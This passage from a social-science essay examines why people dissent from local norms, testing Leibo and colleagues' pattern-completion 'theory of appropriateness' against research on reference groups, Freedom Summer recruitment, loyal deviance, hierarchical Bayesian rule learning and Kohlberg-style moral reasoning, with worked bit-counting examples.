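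A researcher can carry out these edits literally on a simulated Alice, whose memories are a list of sentences, and rerun the dinner hundreds of times. With people, the nearest equivalent is to change what they believe about others. Bicchieri and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bicchieri and Xiao asked participants to divide ten dollars between themselves and someone else. Some were truthfully told that 60% of the dividers in one earlier session had shared about equally, and others were truthfully told that 60% in another had kept nearly as much as they could. The information changed both what people expected of others and what they did. When a divider's estimate of how many others would choose fairly rose from 45% to 50%, the probability of a fair choice rose by about 6%.

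An experiment on dissenters would give members of a minority true but selective news about how other members behave. Doing this to people about to risk prison would be unethical, just as experimenters cannot have fathers make real decisions about their daughters' weddings in a laboratory. Bicchieri and colleagues use vignettes instead, relying on the false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others would act as they would themselves. This makes vignettes weaker evidence about dissent than about ordinary conduct, since a man may sincerely expect the fictional Mr Badji to defy his village and still give in to his own.

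Some dissenters say that they would refuse even if everyone else in their group gave in. In Bicchieri's terms, their preference is unconditional. *The Rules We Live By* treats this as the mark of a moral norm, which demands unconditional commitment, at least in principle. One test is to ask a truthful person whether she would still tell the truth in a world where people systematically lied. But her answer may be wrong. In a footnote, Bicchieri suggests that someone living where murder was daily and accepted would probably resist at first but eventually commit it too. She cites the testimonies of concentration-camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers as evidence of how fragile such commitments can be.

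An unconditional dissenter may still have learned her rule from other people, although she seems to refute the theory because changing the precedents would not change what she does. Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, argue that people learn norms from those around them and, once they have fully acquired a norm, want to obey it for its own sake, apart from any reward or punishment. This motive can be strong enough to lead to martyrdom, although other motives may override it. In their view, a norm is social because of how people acquire it. They criticise Bicchieri for limiting the desire to obey a norm for its own sake to morality, because people also feel it about norms of etiquette, language and logic.

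A defender of the theory of appropriateness can make the same move. Leibo and colleagues describe a "virtual lesion" that deletes a memory from the simulated brain. Deleting a memory before consolidation, the process by which often-retrieved memories pass into the weights of *p*, stops it from influencing conduct. Deleting it afterwards leaves conduct unchanged, much as patients with damage to the hippocampus keep memories they had consolidated before the injury. So if Alice still refuses after a researcher has rewritten every memory of her village, the defender can say that the village's rule is now in her weights.

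This defence is fair, but it needs a different kind of evidence. The edit that matters would be to Alice's childhood, which nobody can change, so researchers would have to compare people who grew up differently. Those who practised the refusal for years among others who shared it should refuse more often than otherwise similar people who did not. In Kelly and Davis's account, people who have acquired a norm also want to enforce it, so if Alice has absorbed her village's rule, she should have disapproved of others eating apples well before she had to refuse one herself. An unconditional dissenter who had been raised to eat apples, had practised eating them and had previously disapproved of people who refused would be a serious problem for the theory.

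### Counting bits

One dinner is too little evidence to tell a good pattern from a lucky guess. Suppose a researcher records 40 yes-or-no choices that Alice makes over a year, 28 that follow local practice and 12 that go against it. The researcher can score every proposed pattern by its code length, the number of bits needed to record the choices with that pattern's help. The fewer bits needed, the better the pattern predicts her choices.

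If a pattern gave probability *q* to what Alice did, encoding that choice takes −log₂ *q* bits. Coin-flipping gives each answer a probability of one half, so it takes exactly 1 bit per choice. If every other pattern gives a probability of 0.9 to the answer it predicts, a correct prediction takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, and a wrong one takes −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.322 bits. One mistake therefore takes about as many bits as 22 correct predictions. Anyone who picks a pattern after seeing the record must also specify which one, which takes log₂ *N* bits when there are *N* equally eligible candidates.

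| Explanation | Correct predictions | Bits to name the pattern | Bits to record the choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local practice | 28 | 0 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| Coin-flipping | none made | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Minority tradition, named in advance | 37 | 0 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Same tradition, picked afterwards from 1,000 | 37 | 10.0 | 15.6 | 25.6 |
| Pattern picked freely from all 2⁴⁰ | 40 | 40 | 6.1 | 46.1 |

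Local practice takes about 4.3 bits for its 28 correct predictions and 39.9 for its 12 mistakes. It does worse than coin-flipping because it assigns such a high probability to conformity each time Alice dissents. If it gave her a 70% chance of conforming, the total would be 35.3 bits, so a fair critic of the reply would use that as the figure to beat.

The minority tradition's 37 correct predictions add 5.6 bits and its three mistakes add 10.0, for a total of 15.6, far lower than either version's. It has to predict Alice's conformity as well as her dissent. A rule that she always opposes her neighbours would correctly predict all 12 refusals but get the other 28 choices wrong, for a total of nearly 95 bits.

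If the researcher finds the same tradition by searching 1,000 candidates afterwards, naming it adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The total of 25.6 bits is still well below the 40 for coin-flipping, so a search after the fact can find a real pattern. The tradition would lose its advantage only if the researcher had searched about 22 million candidates.

The last row shows the result when any pattern is allowed. Forty yes-or-no choices can turn out in 2⁴⁰ ways, about 1.1 trillion, and one of these matches Alice's record perfectly. But singling it out takes 40 bits, as many as writing down her answers one by one. The further 6.1 bits arise because the pattern gives each answer a probability of only 0.9. The charge of emptiness applies here because a perfect fit obtained this way predicts nothing.

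Someone who picks a pattern after the fact must count every pattern they would have accepted, including churches, principles, ancestors and imagined judges. Few people could make that count honestly, so it is safer to name the pattern in advance. The researcher must also fix in advance what the tradition prescribes in each of the 40 cases. If its teaching is vague about ten of them and the researcher interprets it afterwards, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions to choose from, which adds the same 10-bit penalty as the search did.

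By the same arithmetic, an exception invented for a single act is never worth adding, because pointing to one of the 40 choices takes 5.3 bits and correcting a wrong prediction saves only 3.2. Suppose instead that Alice broke with the tradition three times, and that those were the only times she was a guest. The clause "villagers relax the rule when they are guests" would then save 9.5 bits, so it is worth adding if the researcher chose it from fewer than about 700 possible clauses.

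### Four claims that could prove false

Leibo and colleagues also claim in their 2026 paper that, in customary situations, adults who share a culture and a language have nearly the same *p*, so mainly their memories explain why they act differently. A dissenter would count against this claim if she remembered what her neighbours remember, saw the situation and herself as they do, and still refused time after time. Leibo and colleagues treat a language model trained on enough of a culture's writing as a good stand-in for *p*, so researchers could use one to look for her. They would interview dissenters and conformists, give each person's memories to the same model, and use it to predict what that person does next. If the model predicted that everybody would conform, memory would not explain the difference. A defender could still say that the dissenters had unusual weights, since the paper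 presents a shared *p* as a simplifying assumption, but would then need a way to measure those weights before the act.

The paper also holds that implicit norms appear to override explicit ones when the two conflict. A newly learned rule takes a long chain of thought, which distraction can interrupt, whereas an implicit norm needs only a short one. Deliberation can also weaken a new rule. In the paper's example, someone feels obliged to give money to the distant poor, then reflects that much richer people give nothing and concludes that there is no such obligation. A recent convert to a principle can therefore be expected to slip back into local practice when hurried or distracted, and may also do so when there is time to find excuses. It would count against the claim if someone who learned a rule last week, with a lifetime of contrary habit and no support, still refused to follow local practice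 while memorising a string of digits, but the same refusal from a veteran would not, because years of practice could have made the principle implicit.

According to Leibo and colleagues, repetition changes implicit norms and reflection does not. They add that these norms are no more likely to move towards sound arguments than unsound ones. A man might take part in a local practice for decades without a qualm, read one good argument against it, and from then on recoil from the practice at once, without having to recall the argument. He would be evidence against the claim, unless he had rehearsed the argument often enough for that to count as repetition. The theory allows for this, since rehearsal can consolidate an explicit norm, perhaps even during sleep. To keep the claim testable, researchers could have one group rehearse a sound argument and another rehearse an unsound one equally often.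 If the sound argument produced more lasting dissenters, reflection would be contributing something that repetition does not.

The fourth claim is that changing an established convention generally takes collective action. In their earlier paper, Leibo and colleagues write that one person acting alone can disrupt a convention but cannot establish a new one. In the 2026 paper, they cite a 2018 experiment by Centola and colleagues as evidence of a tipping point. Once a minority keeping to its own convention exceeded about 25% of a group, the whole group adopted it. A counterexample would be one person among a hundred whose refusal others copied one at a time, with no organised support, until refusing became the custom. To make the claim testable, "collective" has to mean that many people switch at about the same time, which a record of who switched when could show. Otherwise, a defender might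 call the change collective because others copied her, and no change that spread could count against the claim. The claim is about what follows from dissent, so disproving it would not settle why the first person refused. Because the paper says only that collective action is *generally* required, a critic would need to show that lone dissenters establish new conventions fairly often.

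## Do dissenters conform to a group other than the one around them?

The claim that Alice refuses the apple because of her village belongs to a theory much older than language models. Since the 1940s, sociologists and social psychologists have explained nonconformity by people's attachment to absent groups. They have also collected evidence about who refuses, who goes along, and which groups these people care about.

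### Reference-group theory

Herbert Hyman was the first to use the term "reference group", according to Simply Psychology's *Reference Group in Sociology*. In *The Psychology of Status* (1942), Hyman asked people how they judged their own standing and found that they usually compared themselves with friends, workmates or others in the same occupation, and seldom with the whole population. Their estimates of their standing changed with the group they used. Such a group serves only for comparison. A clerk can compare his salary with his brother-in-law's without caring what the brother-in-law thinks of him. Dissenters conform to another group only if they try to meet its standards, and the classic evidence for that kind of influence comes from Bennington, a women's college in Vermont.

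The psychologist Theodore Newcomb followed Bennington College's students from 1935 to 1939. Most came from wealthy conservative families, while most of their teachers supported Roosevelt's New Deal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students and about two thirds of their parents preferred the Republican, Alf Landon. Among students in their last two years, only 15% preferred Landon, compared with 60% of their parents. A senior who came home a socialist was therefore dissenting from her family and conforming to her college, while one who had stayed conservative was doing the opposite. Some of the conservative seniors Newcomb interviewed knew how much their views differed from the college's but cared more about their parents' opinion. Others kept to a few friends and had hardly noticed the college's politics, so they were not knowingly dissenting from it.

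Robert Merton and Alice Kitt argued in 1950 that people who don't conform to one group are often conforming to another. They drew on wartime surveys in which researchers recorded the attitudes of American privates and checked some months later whom the army had promoted. Privates who shared the army's official views were more likely to rise. Their barracks-mates regarded them as nonconformists, but Merton and Kitt argued that they were conforming to the standards of the ranks they hoped to join. The privates held these attitudes before they were promoted, but officers decide promotions and may simply have favoured men who agreed with them. The result does not show where the privates got their views. Few dissenters resemble an ambitious private, since a conscientious objector, for example, has no promotion to hope for.

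Merton later separated open nonconformity from ordinary rule-breaking. A course text from NPTEL, an Indian teaching programme, explains that his nonconformist publicly admits wanting to change the norms, whereas other deviants act in secret. Rosa Parks fits this description, unlike a fare-dodger. *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range* (Merton, 1949) lists reference groups among the subjects of theories that deal with only a limited part of social life, as germ theory deals with disease. Merton therefore did not need every dissenter to have a reference group.

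By the mid-1950s, researchers were applying the concept of a reference group to social climbers, divided loyalties and audiences' reactions to the mass media. In *Reference Groups as Perspectives* (1955), Tamotsu Shibutani complained that this popularity had brought confusion. He found the term used for groups that people compare themselves with, groups they want to join, and groups whose outlook they adopt. He proposed keeping only the last meaning, in which a reference group supplies a perspective, an ordered view of what the world is like and what one can take for granted in it. This meaning is the closest to pattern completion, because the group's perspective affects how Alice interprets a situation before any question of approval arises. Shibutani also held that the limits of communication, rather than territory or formal membership, set the boundaries of these social worlds. A researcher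 could therefore look for Alice's reference group by finding out whose letters she reads and whom she talks to.

### Wrong's objection

In *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology* (1961), the sociologist Dennis Wrong attacked the picture of human nature that he saw behind concepts such as the reference group. He argued that his colleagues explained social order by assuming that people internalise norms and seek others' approval in order to think well of themselves. He named the reference group as one of the ideas that grew out of the second assumption. Wrong did not dispute that factory workers heed their workmates more than pay incentives, or that soldiers fight better beside their comrades. He objected to treating such findings as a complete account of motives, which left out material interests, sexual desire and the pursuit of power, and neglected people who follow their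 own values and are indifferent to what others think.

Wrong thought that sociologists had borrowed the idea of internalisation from Freud and distorted it. For Freud, someone who has internalised a norm will feel guilty about breaking it, but may break it all the same. If Alice has internalised her village's rule, she might still eat the apple and feel wretched afterwards, so knowing that she accepts the rule is not enough to predict what she will do. Wrong also distinguishes two meanings of "socialised". It can mean becoming human by growing up among other people, which happens to everyone, or being completely shaped by the norms of a particular society, which need not happen to anyone. Likewise, a pattern-completion network that has learned from a culture's writing need not conform to that culture's norms, because the writing includes heresies and satires as well as etiquette books.

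Leibo and colleagues cite Wrong when they deny that people simply conform, and they answer that everyone moves among several communities. That meets the objection that they give each person only one group, but Wrong's complaint was that sociologists recognised only social motives, and more groups just add more motives of that kind. The formal model offers a better answer, because "Alice is hungry" can enter the workspace beside her memories of the village and compete with them. Even then, her hunger affects what she does only through the network's prediction of what hungry people do, which the network learned from a culture. The model therefore contains nothing that resists socialisation, as Wrong thought the body's drives do.

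A different complaint is that sociologists name the reference group only after seeing what a person did. The encyclopedia article *Reference Groups* reports, for example, that Newcomb restated his Bennington findings in terms of the concept for a 1948 textbook by Muzafer Sherif, and that this cleared up several paradoxes for him. By then he knew which students had changed, and he took the college to be the reference group of the seniors who had become liberals and the family to be that of the rest. To test the idea, he would have had to ask first-year students whose opinion they valued and then predict which of them would change.

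O'Shea (2025), in *Social Norms in Transition*, makes the related criticism that Bicchieri's account of reference networks doesn't explain why some people's expectations matter to a person and others' do not. He argues that people follow a group's norms because they identify with the group, whether or not they benefit from doing so. Many Hindus, for example, avoid beef for this reason. He expects people to follow the norms more firmly when their group is in conflict with another or under threat from outside. This helps answer the charge of hindsight, because a researcher can measure identification by questionnaire before anyone has to choose, and then test whether a threat has the predicted effect.

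### Who went to Mississippi?

In the summer of 1964, civil-rights organisations brought hundreds of volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register black voters and teach in temporary schools. As the project began, Klansmen murdered three civil-rights workers. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam used surviving application forms to compare 720 applicants who went with 241 who withdrew.

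The forms are valuable because the applicants filled them in beforehand. Activists interviewed years later may remember more encouragement than they received, or mention it to justify what they did. McAdam could see which organisations each applicant belonged to, what civil-rights work they had already done, and whom they had listed as people to keep informed about their summer. Those who went had belonged to more organisations, had done more civil-rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. The two groups differed much less in their attitudes. McAdam writes in his 1988 book *Freedom Summer*, as quoted in Milan's *Activism and social linkages* (2017), that the volunteers "were not appreciably more committed" than the no-shows.

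Convictions may still have mattered. Everyone in the sample had applied to spend a dangerous summer working for racial equality, so their attitudes differed little. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, even though it strongly affects who becomes a professional. In McAdam's own model, strong agreement with a movement's values disposes people to take part, and their past activism and social ties help them act on that disposition. To compare these influences fairly, he would also have needed to study students who never applied.

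The ties also don't amount to a forecast made in advance, because an applicant's list of friends existed in the spring, but nobody could know which of those friends would be *participants* until they had gone. Two friends who withdrew together because their parents objected would strengthen the correlation even if neither had influenced the other. Predicting that every applicant would go would have been right 75% of the time. Someone who knew only the proportion who went could record all 961 outcomes in about 781 bits, roughly 0.81 for each applicant. Memberships and ties predict successfully only if they reduce that total, and the proper test would be on a new set of applicants.

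McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the same applicants in 1993 because knowing an activist is not enough to make someone join. Most people know both activists and non-activists, who pull them in different directions. McAdam (2001), in *Beyond Structural Analysis*, restates their conclusion as four conditions. Someone must try to recruit the person. The person must come to connect the movement with an identity that matters to them. The people who normally sustain that identity must support the connection. The people who sustain the person's other important identities must not strongly oppose it. Recruitment was much more likely to succeed when one close friend brought about several of these steps in turn.

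Suppose a student thinks of herself as a Christian and also as a good daughter. A friend from her church asks her to come to Mississippi and persuades her that Christians should do this, and the congregation agrees. She goes, unless her parents are firmly against it. The case fits the theory of appropriateness well, since the invitation raises the question of what to do, the friend helps her answer "What kind of person am I?", and the congregation's approval is a sanction in favour of going. McAdam and Paulsen also specify which people's opposition should keep her at home, which Leibo and colleagues leave vague. A researcher could ask her about those people beforehand, in April.

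McAdam rejects the "oversocialized" picture of people and insists that they can choose for themselves. Yet he also thinks that most people routinely protect their main sources of meaning and identity, often by following the wishes of the people whose approval they most depend on. Wrong would probably have seen this as a milder form of approval-seeking. But the claim is only about most people, so it allows for a volunteer who went even though everyone she loved opposed it. She would be a real exception to the four conditions and well worth interviewing.

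### Groups that value independence

Jolanda Jetten, Tom Postmes and Brendan McAuliffe proposed in *"We're All Individuals"* (2002) that people who seem to follow no group, and take pride in it, may have learned this from a group. They compared North Americans, whose culture values individualism, with Indonesians, whose culture places more weight on the collective. North Americans who identified strongly with their nation described themselves as more individualist than weak identifiers did, while Indonesians who identified strongly with theirs described themselves as less individualist. When the researchers manipulated what people believed about their own group's norm, strong identifiers again brought their self-descriptions closer to it.

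The norm also affects how people treat a dissenter. McAuliffe, Jetten, Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg (2003) told participants that their group valued either individualism or collectivism, then had them judge a member who had behaved in an individualist or collectivist way. Participants preferred the collectivist member when the norm was collectivist, but much less so when it was individualist. In the same researchers' 2006 experiments, the member disagreed with the group's opinion. Participants judged this dissenter more favourably if they believed their group valued individualism.

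These experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because the researchers supplied the norm before anyone responded to it. They show that a person's approval of independence can depend on what their group approves of. But it is easy to describe oneself as independent or be kind to someone who is, and none of the participants had to defy anyone.

A norm of independence also doesn't specify what to refuse. If Alice comes from a family that admires people who make up their own minds, she satisfies the norm whether she refuses the apple or eats it, as long as she gives it some thought first. Knowing that she decides for herself is therefore no better than flipping a coin for predicting her 40 choices over a year. It may help predict that she will dissent more often than people from other families, or that she will tolerate dissent in others. But a defender who wants to explain why she refused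 this particular apple still has to find another pattern.

### Dissent out of loyalty

In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008), the psychologist Dominic Packer argued that the people most attached to the group around them may be among the first to defy it, whereas reference-group theory suggests they will be the last. His normative conflict model holds that strongly identified members usually conform, but dissent when they believe a norm is harming the group, because they care enough about the group to risk unpopularity to put things right. Weakly identified members who notice the same harm have less reason to object, and may keep quiet, go along for convenience, or leave.

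In 2009, Packer tested the idea by measuring how strongly students identified with their university and how willing they were to express opinions that went against those of their fellow students. On matters they considered a problem for the whole group, strongly identified students were willing to disagree openly, while weakly identified ones tended to stay silent. In *Loyal Deviance* (2010), Packer and Alison Chasteen had some students consider how a norm of their group might harm the group, and others how it might harm individuals. Strongly identified students became more willing to dissent when they thought about harm to the group. Because the experimenters chose which harm students considered, this is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, but students who voice an unpopular opinion on campus risk much less than dissenters who could go to prison.

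The simplest version of the reply, that a dissenter conforms to a different group, is wrong when her reference group is the group around her. Suppose that the eight people eating apples are Alice's own family, and that she believes the pesticide on the apples is making them ill. She refuses to eat them, and urges her family to stop, because she is devoted to them. A defender can answer that she is still following a pattern, perhaps "people who love their families protect them from harm". But that is a higher-order pattern, and the defender has given up the claim that she follows a different group.

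Loyal dissent also raises a difficulty for the test of rewritten memories. Under the definition of convention sensitivity, more precedents for an act should make it more likely. If a researcher rewrites Alice's memories so that even more of her relatives eat the apples, she will have more reason for alarm and may refuse more stubbornly. The precedents would then influence her in the opposite direction from what the definition predicts. Neither of Packer's studies varied how common people believed a norm to be, though this would be easy to do. Someone who identified strongly with the group and dissented more as the norm became more popular would not fit the definition.

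### A convention without a norm

Leibo and colleagues require a norm to rest on a convention of generic scope, meaning one shared among strangers. A dissenter who takes her standards from a few friends is therefore following a convention but not, strictly speaking, a norm, although her friends' approval is a real sanction. Even if she is sure that everyone ought to refuse, the theory's definition counts only the local practice as normative.

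Leibo and colleagues make this restriction deliberately. They say in a footnote that their theory mainly concerns what is appropriate among strangers, and that other theories may be better suited to friends, co-workers and families. They add that norms are not sensitive to personal relationships. But personal relationships were among the things that distinguished the volunteers who went to Mississippi from those who stayed at home, so the reply depends heavily on something the theory's account of norms leaves out. The model of individual decisions can still include a friend's example, since a memory of a friend is a memory like any other. However, the reply cannot rely on the two conjectures that populations tend to keep their norms and that newcomers adopt them, because these concern norms rather than the habits of a small circle.

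A dissenter with a larger group behind her, by contrast, may be following a norm. Under the formal definition, choosing one act over another is normative if *at least one* convention of generic scope favours it, so two opposite acts can both be normative in the same place. If a national church condemned eating apples while the rest of the country encouraged it, Alice would follow a norm whether she ate or refused. In 1964, a volunteer could break the norms of white Mississippi and still count on the approval of many strangers in the civil-rights movement. Whether a dissenter follows a norm thus depends on how many people share her standards, even if she would have acted the same way with only five friends behind her.

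The size of the group should matter more for how long dissent lasts. Leibo and colleagues argue that a narrow convention is much easier to change than a generic one, because fewer people have to change together. If five friends abandon a cause, someone whose refusal depended on them should soon abandon it too, while a member of a large movement should be able to lose five friends and carry on. McAdam found that the Freedom Summer volunteers who were still active in the 1980s had both stronger organisational affiliations and more continuing ties to other activists than those who had stopped. Separating the two influences would require finding volunteers who had kept their affiliations but lost their ties to other activists, or the reverse.

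## Do dissenters apply abstract principles, and where do the principles come from?

Many of the volunteers who went to Mississippi would probably have said they went because segregation was wrong, whether or not a friend was going. The reply that dissent completes a higher-order or minority pattern covers them only if people can learn a general rule from particular cases and then apply it against a practice that everyone around them follows. It is puzzling how people could do this when those who taught them the rule also break it.

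### Learning a rule from cases

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses an example from Nelson Goodman to explain how people can learn abstract rules. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. Normally she could infer little from a single marble, but she now has reason to think that every bag in the stack is uniform. She therefore concludes that the rest of the new bag is black too. Her belief about the stack is an overhypothesis, a piece of abstract knowledge that limits which specific hypotheses she considers.

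In the model, she estimates the mix of colours in each bag and, at the same time, two numbers for the whole stack: α, which is small when each bag is nearly all one colour, and β, the overall share of black marbles. After she draws one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is also black is (1 + αβ)/(1 + α). This is about 0.95 if α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, but only 0.32 if α is 10 and β is 0.25. How much she can infer from one marble therefore depends on what she has seen in *other* bags.

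People do reason like this. Kemp and colleagues describe an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and others asked participants to imagine meeting one member of an island tribe, a brown-skinned, obese man. Participants concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but estimated that far fewer were obese. They often explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight.

Alice can learn how far rules extend in a similar way. Suppose she has met 19 rules, about lying, borrowing, trespassing and so on, and none made an exception for a particular kind of case. If she started with no idea how common exceptions were, the chance that the next rule has one is 1 in 21, so the odds are 20 to 1 that the rule against accepting stolen goods covers apples as well as cloth and tools.

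At dinner, Alice sees other people eating apples that she knows are stolen. Either they are breaking the rule or it exempts fruit. Suppose a diner would take a stolen apple with probability 0.9 if fruit were exempt, and with probability 0.3 if it were not, since people do break rules. Each diner who takes one triples the odds in favour of an exemption. After one diner, Alice should still be 87% sure that the rule covers apples (odds of 20 to 3). After two she should be 69% sure, and after three only 43%. If all eight diners decided independently, she should be almost certain that fruit is exempt.

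But if seven of them copied the host, the eight diners provide only one piece of evidence, and Alice should remain 87% sure. Treating like cases alike then outweighs the local exception. Alice is extending a rule that people already accept rather than inventing one, as J. L. Mackie thought moral reformers mostly do. The calculation also makes testable predictions. Alice should be less confident in the rule if she is told that each diner decided alone, or if she grew up with less experience of consistent rules. If she had met only four such rules, two independent diners would be enough to make an exemption the more likely explanation.

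Hierarchical learning explains how Alice could learn what the rule is, but not why she holds herself to it. She could be certain that it covers apples and still predict, correctly, that anyone at this table will eat one. She acts as she predicts she will, so for her to follow the rule, it also has to outweigh eight examples of people doing the opposite.

### Copying values and making them consistent

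*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) separates the question of how people apply principles from the question of where the principles come from. In its model, each simulated person gives some weight to each of six principles, which favour herself, her kin, her group, people she exchanges help with, members of a wider cooperative community, and everybody. How much she cares about someone is the sum of the weights of the principles that apply to him, plus any personal attachment. A learner infers people's weights by watching them trade off one person's welfare against another's. The learner assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so a few observations of some members help predict the rest.

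*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) extends the approach to dilemmas with two options, again treating each person's principles as variations on a group norm. In such a model, an observer who has seen few of Alice's choices will expect her to share her group's values, and could predict her dissent only after seeing some of her earlier choices.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then propose two ways a learner sets her own weights. In external alignment, she moves towards the values of the people she cares about, starting with whoever brought her up. She may later copy an admired figure such as Martin Luther King. This is close to the reply's minority pattern, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that copying can only spread and blend the values already present in a society, not produce new ones.

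In internal alignment, the learner adjusts her principles to fit her feelings about particular people. In a simplified case, Alice cares fully about members of her own group (scored as 1) and not at all about outsiders (scored as 0). She knows five outsiders and becomes fond of one of them, so her feeling for him is now also 1. The model chooses the weights that minimize the total squared gap between her principles and her feelings, which are 0.8 on her own group and 0.2 on everybody. She now has some concern for the other four outsiders, though she has no particular feelings about them.

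Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society that cared mostly about kin and its own group. In each generation, some people became attached to a randomly chosen person other than their caregiver. When 25% did so, concern for people outside the group became dominant after three generations, but at 5% very little changed. When people instead formed attachments to those they met often, who were mostly from their own group, the same shift took around ten generations even at 25%. Without internal alignment, values hardly changed at any of these rates.

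This is a problem for the reply, because in this model the change starts with affection, which need not have any precedent. A defender can answer that Alice's fondness for an outsider is one more memory in her workspace, and that people learn the demand for consistency from others. Both may be true, but rewriting her memories of how her neighbours treat outsiders would not remove her affection for this outsider, so her dissent would be only partly convention-sensitive.

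The model is also less useful for predicting who will dissent than it first appears. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the attachments by hand and do not model how they form. They also acknowledge that people can remove an inconsistency in more than one way. A father who despises gay people and learns that his child is gay might widen his principles, but he might instead make an exception for his child or love the child less. He could also live with the inconsistency. Their example of Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who befriends the runaway slave Jim, fits this last possibility better than the one they use it to illustrate. Huck decides to help Jim while believing that he will go to hell for it. He breaks with local practice without thinking he is right, so he is not the kind of dissenter the reply has to explain.

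### The Berkeley sit-in

Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development provided an early test of whether people with principles act on them. Kohlberg gave people moral dilemmas and sorted their reasons, rather than their decisions, into six stages. He called stages 3 and 4 conventional and stages 5 and 6 principled. If dissenters act on higher-order patterns, they should be more common at the principled stages than at the conventional ones.

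In the autumn of 1964, students returned to the University of California at Berkeley from civil-rights work in the South and found that new regulations banned political activity on campus. Haan (1983) recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* that about four months of debate and broken agreements ended in civil disobedience and a mass arrest. The psychologists Norma Haan, Brewster Smith and Jeanne Block compared activists with other students in a 1968 paper. Fraenkel (1980), in *The Relationship between Moral Thought and Moral Action*, gives the share of students at each stage of moral reasoning who joined the sit-in.

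| Stage | What makes an act right | Share who sat in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | It serves one's own interests, including through exchanges of favours | 80% |
| 3 and 4 | Other people approve of it, or law and established rules require it | 10% |
| 5 | It respects rights and procedures that people have agreed on | 50% |
| 6 | It follows universal principles of justice | 80% |

The difference between the conventional and principled students fits the reply, but the figure for stage 2 does not. According to Fraenkel, stage 2 students, who reasoned mainly about their own interests, sat in as often as those who reasoned from universal justice. They may have resented a ban that restricted them. An observer could not have told from the sit-in alone which students were following a principle. Nor was knowing a student's reasoning in advance always enough to predict whether they would sit in. Stage 5 students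 were five times as likely to do so as conventional students, but predicting what a particular stage 5 student would do was no easier than predicting a coin toss.

One advantage of the principled stages as an explanation is that they also predict some conduct other than dissent. Fraenkel describes an experiment in which a researcher paid people in advance to fill in a questionnaire and trusted them to post it back within a week. All the stage 5 participants returned it on time, compared with over 70% at stage 4 and about 30% at stages 2 and 3. A principle ought to lead people to keep a promise as well as, sometimes, to oppose a regulation. But Fraenkel warns that few participants in such studies reached the principled stages, and one study of cheating had only nine.

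It is also unclear whether the principles came before the protest. Haan recalls that some students told the researchers it wasn't their fault they hadn't been arrested, because the police wouldn't let them into the building. So the researchers were still discussing their plans with students after the arrests, when the protesters had already spent months arguing about rights. The protesters could have learned from the movement to give principled reasons. The principled activists also differed from other students in family background and in how active they were in organisations, and Haan describes active protesters generally as coming from liberal families. McAdam's findings about Freedom Summer would lead us to expect students with such connections to protest whatever their stage.

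### Answering as a radical

Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone suggested in 1983 that tests of moral reasoning largely measure political allegiance. They used the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire developed from Kohlberg's theory. Respondents read a dilemma and rank a list of considerations, and they score higher when they rank the principled ones higher. Left-wing students scored higher than moderate and right-wing students. The researchers then asked moderate and right-wing students to retake the test as a political radical would, and their scores went up.

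This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a low score reflects an earlier stage of development, since people can't move to a later stage just because they are asked to. The students evidently recognised principled considerations but did not normally choose them. Emler and colleagues concluded that the differences between adults reflected their politics. On this view, a student who ranks "human rights" above "the law" is partly showing which political side she is on. *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* describes a similar test in a different political culture. Seventy-five politically active students and graduates answered from their own perspective and from a contrasting one, and the results again supported Emler's interpretation.

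The theory of appropriateness fits these findings well. The instruction changed the student's answer to the question "What sort of person am I?", and she completed the radical's pattern as fluently as her own, as we would expect if people who share a culture have nearly the same network *p*. But this explanation turns the reply's first form, in which the dissenter follows a principle, into its second, in which she follows a group. Answering as a radical also requires no sacrifice, so the experiment does not show that taking on the identity would get anybody to join a sit-in.

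Kohlberg's defenders accept that moral and political reasoning are related but deny that they are the same. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, which lists Emler's charge among six common objections, holds that the theory is best suited to society-wide issues. Politics also concerns such issues, so we should expect some overlap. Defenders have also argued that scores help predict people's choices even after researchers control for political attitudes. They could add that the role-played answers show what students think radicals say, but don't explain why left-wing students rank the considerations as they do when answering for themselves.

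Cases in which a principle conflicts with a party's interests would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a university banned only conservative groups from campus. A radical who defends free speech on principle should object as strongly as she did in 1964, while one who defends it to show her political allegiance should find reasons to accept the ban. Researchers could ask both students about such a ban before anyone proposed one.

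### Turiel's rival account

The psychologist Elliot Turiel, who began in Kohlberg's tradition, explains dissent without relying on parties or advanced reasoning. In his view, even young children distinguish moral rules from conventions, which Kohlberg had thought people did only late in development. Asked whether it is all right to break a rule if the teacher allows it, children typically say yes about a dress code but no about hitting another child, because they can see that hitting hurts. If Turiel is right, a person with little education and no movement behind her can judge a local practice unfair because she sees what it does to people, and some children might hold out against a majority for the same reason.

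Some of Turiel's evidence comes from people whom local practice subordinates. In 1994, Cecilia Wainryb and Turiel reported interviews with Druze in Israel, a traditional and strongly patriarchal Arab community. They asked about conflicts in which a husband or father forbids something his wife or daughter wants to do. Druze women and girls often said the woman should give in, because defying the man could have serious consequences for her. Yet many also thought it unfair that he had this power. Turiel also draws on the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod's descriptions of Bedouin women in Egypt who quietly evaded men's control, for instance by resisting arranged marriages.

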